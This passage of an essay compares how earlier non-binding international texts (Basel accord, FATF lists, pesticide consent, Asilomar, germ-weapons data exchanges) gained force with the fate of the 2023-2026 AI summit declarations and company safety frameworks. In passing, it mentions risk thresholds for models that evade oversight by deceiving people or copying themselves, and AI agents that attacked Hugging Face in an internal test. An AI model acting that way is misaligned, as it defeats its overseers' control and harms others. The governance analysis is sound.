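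Under the accord, international banks were to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan counted at its full value, a home mortgage at half, and a rich country's government bonds at zero. A bank with $100 million of each would have risk-weighted assets of 100 + 50 + 0 = $150 million, so it would need $12 million of capital.

Each government then wrote the Basel Committee's minimum capital standard into its own law or regulation. American agencies issued rules in early 1989, the European Community passed directives the same year, and Japan's finance ministry instructed its banks to comply. The deadline was the end of 1992. From then on, a bank that fell below the minimum was breaking domestic rules, and its supervisor could stop it from paying dividends or even close it. In 1993 the Committee confirmed that the large international banks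 in its member countries were meeting the standard. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, though most had no part in writing it.

National adoption gave the accord force but also let governments weaken later versions. In 2014 the Committee assessed how closely members' rules matched Basel III and found the European Union's "materially non-compliant". American regulators did not propose rules for the last part of Basel III until July 2023, more than five years after the Committee agreed on it. In September 2024, after banks objected, they said they would soften the proposal.

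Enforcement did not make the original accord a good rule. It required little capital for some assets, which gave banks a reason to buy more of those assets or to restructure their loans to qualify for the lower requirement. Many banks that needed rescuing in 2008 had held more than the minimum capital shortly before.

### Money laundering: lists and access to banks

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. The following April it published forty recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks know who their customers are. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF added measures against the financing of terrorism within about seven weeks.

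The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are not legally binding, and at first the FATF had members evaluate one another. These evaluations did not cover countries outside the group, where criminals could still open accounts. In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines, Panama and Liechtenstein. It told financial institutions in member countries to give special attention to business with those on the list. A bank in New York or Frankfurt then had to ask more questions about each transaction or turn the customer away.

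The Philippines is an example of how the pressure worked. The country had strict bank secrecy and no law against money laundering. In June 2001 the FATF threatened further countermeasures unless the Philippines passed one by 30 September, and President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo signed a law on 29 September. The FATF judged the law too weak, partly because banks had to report only very large transactions, and set another deadline for March 2003. The Philippine Congress passed amendments days before that deadline. The FATF took the country off the list in February 2005.

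Filipinos working abroad were sending home billions of dollars a year, much of it through foreign banks, so countermeasures could have hurt millions of families. The FATF could put pressure on the Philippine Congress through its members' instructions to their own banks, even though no court or treaty gave it power over the Congress.

Russia passed a law in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003, so a country that had been listed could later judge others. The FATF removed the last country from the original list in 2006 and later replaced that list with two new ones, popularly called the grey list and the black list. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the FATF's standards, as members or through regional bodies.

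The method depends on unequal power. Koremenos (2014) cites the legal scholar Cogan's argument that informal arrangements can reflect differences in power that states cannot formally acknowledge. A treaty giving about thirty governments the right to judge all the others would have been very hard to negotiate. Critics pointed out that the 2000 list named no FATF members, although some American states let people set up companies without revealing who owned them.

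A government can also pass the required law and then fail to apply it. Since 2013, the FATF's evaluators have therefore looked at results, such as prosecutions and confiscated money, as well as laws. Some banks have responded to the pressure by refusing to serve charities and poor countries, which is cheaper than checking every customer. Enforcement through markets can thus harm innocent people, who have no obvious place to appeal.

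### Hazardous chemicals: conversion into a treaty

In the early 1980s, companies could legally export pesticides that were banned in their own countries. Many importing countries had no laboratory to test the products and did not know about the bans. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme adopted guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987.

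In 1989 the two agencies added a prior informed consent procedure. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical would notify the agencies, and experts would summarize the risks for importing countries. Each country would then say whether it would accept future shipments, and exporting governments would pass these decisions on to their companies. More than 150 countries eventually took part. Chemical companies accepted the procedure partly because some campaigners and legislators wanted a complete ban on exporting products that were illegal at home, which would have been worse for the companies.

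Under the voluntary procedure, if a country refused a chemical and a foreign company shipped it anyway, the exporting government had broken no legal duty. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding version by 2000. Formal negotiations began in March 1996 and finished two years later, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998.

The negotiators had little to invent because countries had already appointed offices to receive notices, the forms existed, and the first treaty list of 27 chemicals came largely from the voluntary one. The Chernobyl conventions had similarly drawn on existing IAEA guidelines, though governments negotiated them in response to a disaster, unlike the chemicals treaty.

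The convention took effect in February 2004, after 50 ratifications. Until then, governments applied its new procedure voluntarily, so the delay of more than five years did less damage than it might have. Since 2004, exporting countries that belong to the convention have been legally required to make their companies respect other parties' decisions. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

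The convention is fairly shallow in the sense used by Downs and his colleagues, because it bans nothing and importing governments can still accept any chemical on the list. Adding a chemical requires consensus. A few countries, including producers, have used that rule since 2006 to keep out chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, even though the convention's scientific committee recommended listing it. A text can therefore become legally binding and still let a few members block its application to the most valuable products.

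### Genetic engineering: conditions on grants

The fastest of these cases began with scientists in the early 1970s, when researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and some of them worried about creating a dangerous microbe. The biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed his plan to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards.

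About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA research. They had no authority to impose rules, but they agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that researchers should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory as an extra barrier.

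The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, could set conditions on its grants. An advisory committee turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules, which the NIH issued in June 1976, 16 months after the meeting. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the rules and set up committees to check their laboratories. Other federal agencies adopted the same conditions.

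In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted altered genes into patients in Italy and Israel without the required approval. The NIH acted on the threat in 1981 and withdrew some of his funding. It could punish him for experiments abroad because he still wanted US grants.

The guidelines were also easy to change. The NIH relaxed them repeatedly, starting in 1978, as experiments turned out to be safer than many people had feared. A treaty signed in 1975 might have kept rules based on those early fears in force for much longer.

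Grant conditions apply only to people who want the grant, so private companies did not have to follow them, although many promised to. Congress considered several bills to cover these companies but passed none. The system worked fairly well because most of the relevant research was then done in universities that depended on public money. It would have been much less effective in a field where private companies paid for the leading work.

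### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspections, so in September 1986 the parties tried to reduce suspicion by promising to exchange information every year on their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, and relevant research and contacts between scientists. The exchanges began in 1987. In 1991 the parties also agreed to report on vaccine factories, national laws, and past weapons and defence programmes.

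The promise to submit data was political, although governments made it under a binding treaty. Between 1987 and 1995, only 70 of the 139 parties submitted any data, and only 11 did so every year. Participation has since improved, but in recent years only around half of the parties have taken part.

Even a completed form proves little, because no international body has the power to check whether it is accurate. For many years there was also no permanent staff to chase missing forms. Soviet officials filled in the early forms while hiding their germ weapons programme. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but other governments considered its account incomplete.

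Governments then tried to make the system binding. Experts studied ways to verify compliance in 1992 and 1993, and a group open to all parties began negotiating in 1995. By March 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant sites and created an organisation to visit some of them and investigate suspected breaches.

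On 25 July 2001 the American representative, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would not catch determined cheats but would put American defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations collapsed within weeks. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Visitors could miss a small weapons laboratory, since it can look much like a vaccine laboratory and use the same equipment, but a cheat would still have to hide more from visitors than from a process that only required filling in a form.

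That autumn, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The attacks came only weeks after the talks had failed, but they did not revive the protocol. At a review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. The attacks led instead to a large increase in American spending on biodefence, which left the US government with more laboratories to protect from foreign inspectors.

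Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for custom DNA, and that states would only have to clarify this. But it predicts that governments would struggle to reach consensus even on that.

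### What studies of treaties have found

The Biological Weapons Convention raises doubts about whether even a binding treaty would be enough. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, studied the effects of treaties statistically. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effect of a treaty involving more than two countries, then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

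Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their makers intended. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. The GATT was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic favour and face few consequences for ignoring them.

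Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association, which counts against scholars' recommendations to use openness and assistance instead of punishment. Treaties also seemed less effective when more countries had negotiated them, as one would expect if each additional government weakens the text.

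Studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signing found the largest changes. Those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none, according to *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's own article for Democracy Without Borders. He concludes that treaties work mainly by influencing what governments consider normal. If so, a declaration might achieve much of the same effect without ratification. But governments may also change their laws before they ratify because they know they will be bound, in which case the legal force matters even though its effect appears early.

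The review is the broadest evidence available, though it has serious limits. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed policy area, enforcement and the number of countries among the planned analyses before the researchers saw the results.

Researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny share of the more than 250,000 treaties, and they study those for which they can find data. This problem is worst for security treaties. A nuclear treaty may be meant to prevent a war that probably would not have happened in most years anyway, and statistical tests cannot easily detect that kind of success.

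States also choose which treaties to join. A government that was already about to reform may sign a treaty, which then seems to have caused the reform. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts this bias but argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them afterwards. According to *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018), some apparent gains from human rights treaties may only reflect long-term trends.

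The evidence on single treaties can be thin too. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which measured that convention's effect on child deaths and vaccination, identified only one earlier quantitative analysis of its adoption. It also noted that results for human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. Scholars also define "effective" differently. Some ask whether an agreement solved the problem and others whether it changed laws or behaviour, according to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*.

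The finding on enforcement needs particular care because governments do not add penalties to treaties at random. If they add them mostly when they already mean to comply, the finding would overstate the benefit of penalties. They may instead add them when the temptation to cheat is strongest, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, and then some of the benefit would be hidden. The review also covers only treaties, so it cannot show whether a declaration would have worked better or worse in the same situation.

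### What separates the hardened texts from the failed one

Whether an agreement is legally binding explains little of the difference. The Basel accord and the FATF's recommendations were not binding, yet they changed the law in most of the world. The data exchanges were part of a binding treaty, but about half of the parties still ignore them.

| Text | First agreed | Somebody could enforce it from | Time taken | What an offender could lose |
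|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar recommendations | February 1975 | June 1976 | 16 months | Research grants |
| Basel accord | July 1988 | 1989 to end of 1992 | Up to four and a half years | Freedom to pay dividends, or a banking licence |
| FATF recommendations | April 1990 | June 2000 | Ten years | Easy access to foreign banks |
| Prior informed consent | 1989 | February 2004 | About 14 years | Lawful exports to countries that refuse a chemical |
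| Germ weapons data exchanges | September 1986 | Never | 40 years so far | Nothing |

The clearest difference is that in each case where a declaration became enforceable, someone already controlled something the others wanted. The NIH controlled grants, American and British regulators controlled access to the New York and London markets, and the FATF's members controlled access to the banks that move money around the world. Exporting governments could stop their own companies' shipments. Nobody could withhold anything comparable from a state that submitted no data on its laboratories. The table also suggests that declarations become enforceable fastest when one body can act alone and slowest when governments must ratify a treaty, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

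An influential group also wanted the rule to become firmer, or at least preferred that to the alternative. American banks wanted their Japanese rivals to hold as much capital as they did. Biologists wanted to resume their work without Congress passing a law, and chemical companies feared an export ban. But American drug companies and defence officials thought a germ weapons protocol would harm their interests, and their government could block it.

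Compliance was also easier to check in the cases where declarations became enforceable. A supervisor can read a bank's accounts, anyone can see whether the Philippines has passed a law, and customs officers can stop a drum of pesticide. Inspectors under the proposed germ weapons protocol would have had to enter laboratories containing military and commercial secrets, and might still have been unable to tell whether the work there was for defence or attack.

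Each successful text also had a body that kept working on it. The Basel Committee graded national rules, the FATF sent evaluators, UN agencies circulated import decisions, and an NIH committee revised the guidelines. On the three scales of hardness, these texts began with little or no obligation but a fair amount of precision and delegation. The data exchanges used precise forms, but nobody had the power to judge the answers.

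The same pattern appears in a voluntary code that the World Health Organization adopted in 2010 to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from poor countries that needed them. Researchers questioned officials and other experts in four high-income countries 11 months later and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had not significantly changed policy, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*. The study draws on earlier work by Hoffman and Røttingen, who argue that agreements with social aims need incentives that match the participants' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-resourced groups that push for action. Rich countries short of nurses had an incentive to keep recruiting, and the code had no penalties.

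These conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than to create. The four texts that became enforceable are well-known successes, and their histories differ in so many ways that nobody can say which condition is indispensable. They do show that enforcement can begin years after a text is issued. The FATF issued recommendations for a decade before its members used their banks to enforce them on outsiders, and for most of that time an observer could reasonably have called the recommendations unenforceable.

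## What the AI declarations of 2023 to 2026 have changed

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, and each ended with a non-binding text. Three years is short compared with the decade that passed before the money laundering recommendations had an enforcer, but several of the summit promises had deadlines that have passed and others have entered national law, so their outcomes can be checked.

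### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited China despite objections from some politicians in the governing party, and China endorsed the declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But its signatories promised only to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI, keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

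The more practical promises came on the second day, without China. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said beforehand that some sessions would be for like-minded countries. Representatives of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and agreed that models should be tested for dangerous abilities before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments would "plan" to build their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where a model would be used. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

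Leaving China out probably made it easier to discuss national security tests. It also meant that the country with the second-largest AI industry had no part in the testing arrangements that followed.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China signed neither, according to the lists in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

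The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This was a reasonable start on defining the kind of trigger that an emergency mechanism needs.

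Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made a stronger promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French summit. Each framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

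No government at any of the four summits promised anything as demanding, but each company would choose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The EU, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China and India, signed the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

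Their reasons were different. The American government warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The organisers had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and many who attended thought it was more like a trade show for AI than a meeting about managing it, according to Chesterman. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to prepare. Nearly two years later, the governments that joined a separate French initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, still set no shared limits.

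The Paris statement's most concrete promise about governance was to start the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI. Both now exist. But UN members had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact, five months before Paris, to create them, so the summit deserves little of the credit.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country, and delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

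Its wording helps explain why so many governments could accept it. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The signatories mostly "take note" of projects, such as a shared collection of technical resources and a set of principles for retraining workers. On danger, they agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Leading companies separately promised to share information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The additional testing would help the many countries whose languages current tests cover poorly.

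Amba Kak, who helps run the American research group AI Now Institute, told the AFP news agency that Washington's signature showed the declaration was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urging governments to build binding ones on them. Kak's reading fits Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme. The United States still opposed global rules, as it had in Paris, and the head of its delegation rejected them at the New Delhi meeting, but the declaration included almost nothing it opposed.

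The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### The institutes and the scientific report

The clearest result of the first two summits is that governments can now test advanced models themselves. In late 2024 the British institute and its new American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results. The companies gave the institutes access under voluntary agreements.

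Leaders in Seoul had also said they aimed to build an international network of such bodies. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the EU. Kenya was the only developing country among them, and China was not a member. The institutes have since run joint exercises to test the same model in several languages or compare ways of testing AI agents. This technical work is slow, but governments would need it to understand one another's findings in an emergency.

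The political commitment behind the institutes soon weakened. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network removed "safety" from its name in December. The new names don't necessarily mean the work has changed, and the British institute has since published some of the best evidence on how fast AI's hacking abilities are growing. The greater weakness is that the network's members have no duty to warn each other. The leaders in Seoul said only that cooperation "may include" monitoring safety incidents.

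Governments at Bletchley also asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on what researchers know about AI's risks. His team delivered an interim version for Seoul, a full one before Paris and a second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), before New Delhi. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's, advised on the first full report, so the project kept a link to China that the institutes' network lacks. A yearly report is too slow to guide officials during an accident, but it can give them common terms and an agreed account of the risks beforehand.

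### How well companies kept their promises

Four companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 had still not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). All three Chinese signatories were among the eight. Two other companies had published less than a full framework. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung released a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

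Publishing a framework is easier than fulfilling the rest of the pledge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

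Companies scored lowest on some of the subjects that matter most in an emergency. None scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul pledge was meant to make them say when a risk becomes intolerable. They tended to use words such as "severe" without explaining how to tell whether a model met the description. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

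These marks are harsh for a young industry, because airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Much of the gap therefore comes from choices companies could change now. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

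Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 leading companies had kept eight commitments. The White House began obtaining these in July 2023, four months before Bletchley. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13 per cent.

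Companies scored an average of 17 per cent on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 scored zero. Some of these 11 may have had good security but preferred not to describe it. Others largely do not develop their own models, so the promise barely applied to them. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and that companies had promised to publish information on only some of them.

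The study also can't show how much the companies did because of their promises. A firm that already tested its models for dangerous abilities could score well without changing anything, which is the problem Downs and his colleagues identified in treaties.

### Promises that change

Companies can also stay within their commitments by rewriting them. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of the framework from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, xAI said it would have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider competitors' models when deciding whether an extra risk is acceptable. If several companies do this, each can lower its standards because another has.

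*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of company frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the changes, a reader of the company's account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. Companies were more likely to fail to disclose a weakening (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent). The overall figure falls to 30 per cent if a change counts as disclosed when the company at least mentioned its general subject.

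An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of change.

Anthropic openly made the most important revision. In 2023 it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

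The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace. It said that developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

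Schelling used hockey helmets to illustrate this difficulty, and the argument is plausible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses an economic model of competing laboratories, also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pledge that lapses when rivals catch up gives the public little protection when it would matter most. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

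Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It could answer that the commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains why, and that it explained its own change at length. It is debatable whether that explanation is enough, and no institution has the authority to decide.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

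The Seoul frameworks gained some legal force because lawmakers drew on them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework and send it, along with every later update, to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

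Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code remains voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. After four months, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use this power.

California went further in holding companies to their own commitments. Its law setting deadlines for incident reports, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as one. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier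 AI Models* (April 2026).

These laws largely let companies decide what their frameworks contain. Under California's law, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It does not have to list what it changed, though Zhu argues that a list would be more useful than an explanation. The law may also apply to a different document from the one the public knows. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The first three are no longer on the company's site, so readers can't check the log against them.

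Lawmakers have been much less willing to enforce the promise not to release a dangerous model. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The law he signed a year later mainly requires disclosure. Even that law could be vulnerable, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

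Treaties have moved more slowly than declarations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states, but it still had fewer than five at the end of 2025.

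The convention would do little in an AI emergency. National defence is outside its scope, governments can exempt activities that protect national security, and each party has considerable freedom in applying it to private companies. Negotiations began before Bletchley, so the convention is not a summit declaration that became a treaty.

### Which promises gained force

| Promise | Where made | Result by December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
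|---|---|---|---|
| Build public capacity to test models | Bletchley | Institutes at work, with access mostly by consent | Nobody |
| Agree on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul (governments) | No shared thresholds | Nobody |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul (companies) | 12 of 20 companies by late 2025 | The EU and California, for large developers |
| Do not develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks | Seoul (companies) | Still voluntary, and weakened by Anthropic | Nobody, in most cases |
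| Start the UN panel and Dialogue | Paris, after the Global Digital Compact | Both at work | Nobody |

Governments mostly kept the promises they could carry out with their own staff and money. They could open an institute or pay for a report without anyone enforcing the promise. Agreeing on thresholds required them to decide together what level of danger they would refuse to accept, and they missed the deadline.

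The duty to publish a framework quickly became law in California, 20 months after Seoul. The Asilomar recommendations took a similar time, 16 months, to become a condition of research grants. As with the Basel accord, legislators wrote an informal standard into their own law and applied it to companies that wanted to do business in their territory. The EU can offer or withhold access to a market of about 450 million people, and many leading developers are based in California.

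Some of this would probably have happened without the summits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023. The Seoul commitments led more companies to adopt such frameworks and gave legislators evidence that the practice was feasible. Nobody can say how much time the commitments saved.

The companies' promise to stop has not become binding in the same way. Stopping is a bigger commitment than publishing a document, because a company that stops could lose its place in the market. The White House Accord adds outside audits but no power to enforce a halt. The EU comes closest to having that power, since the Commission can order a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The developer could still train the model and use it internally, and the agents that attacked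 Hugging Face were in an internal test.
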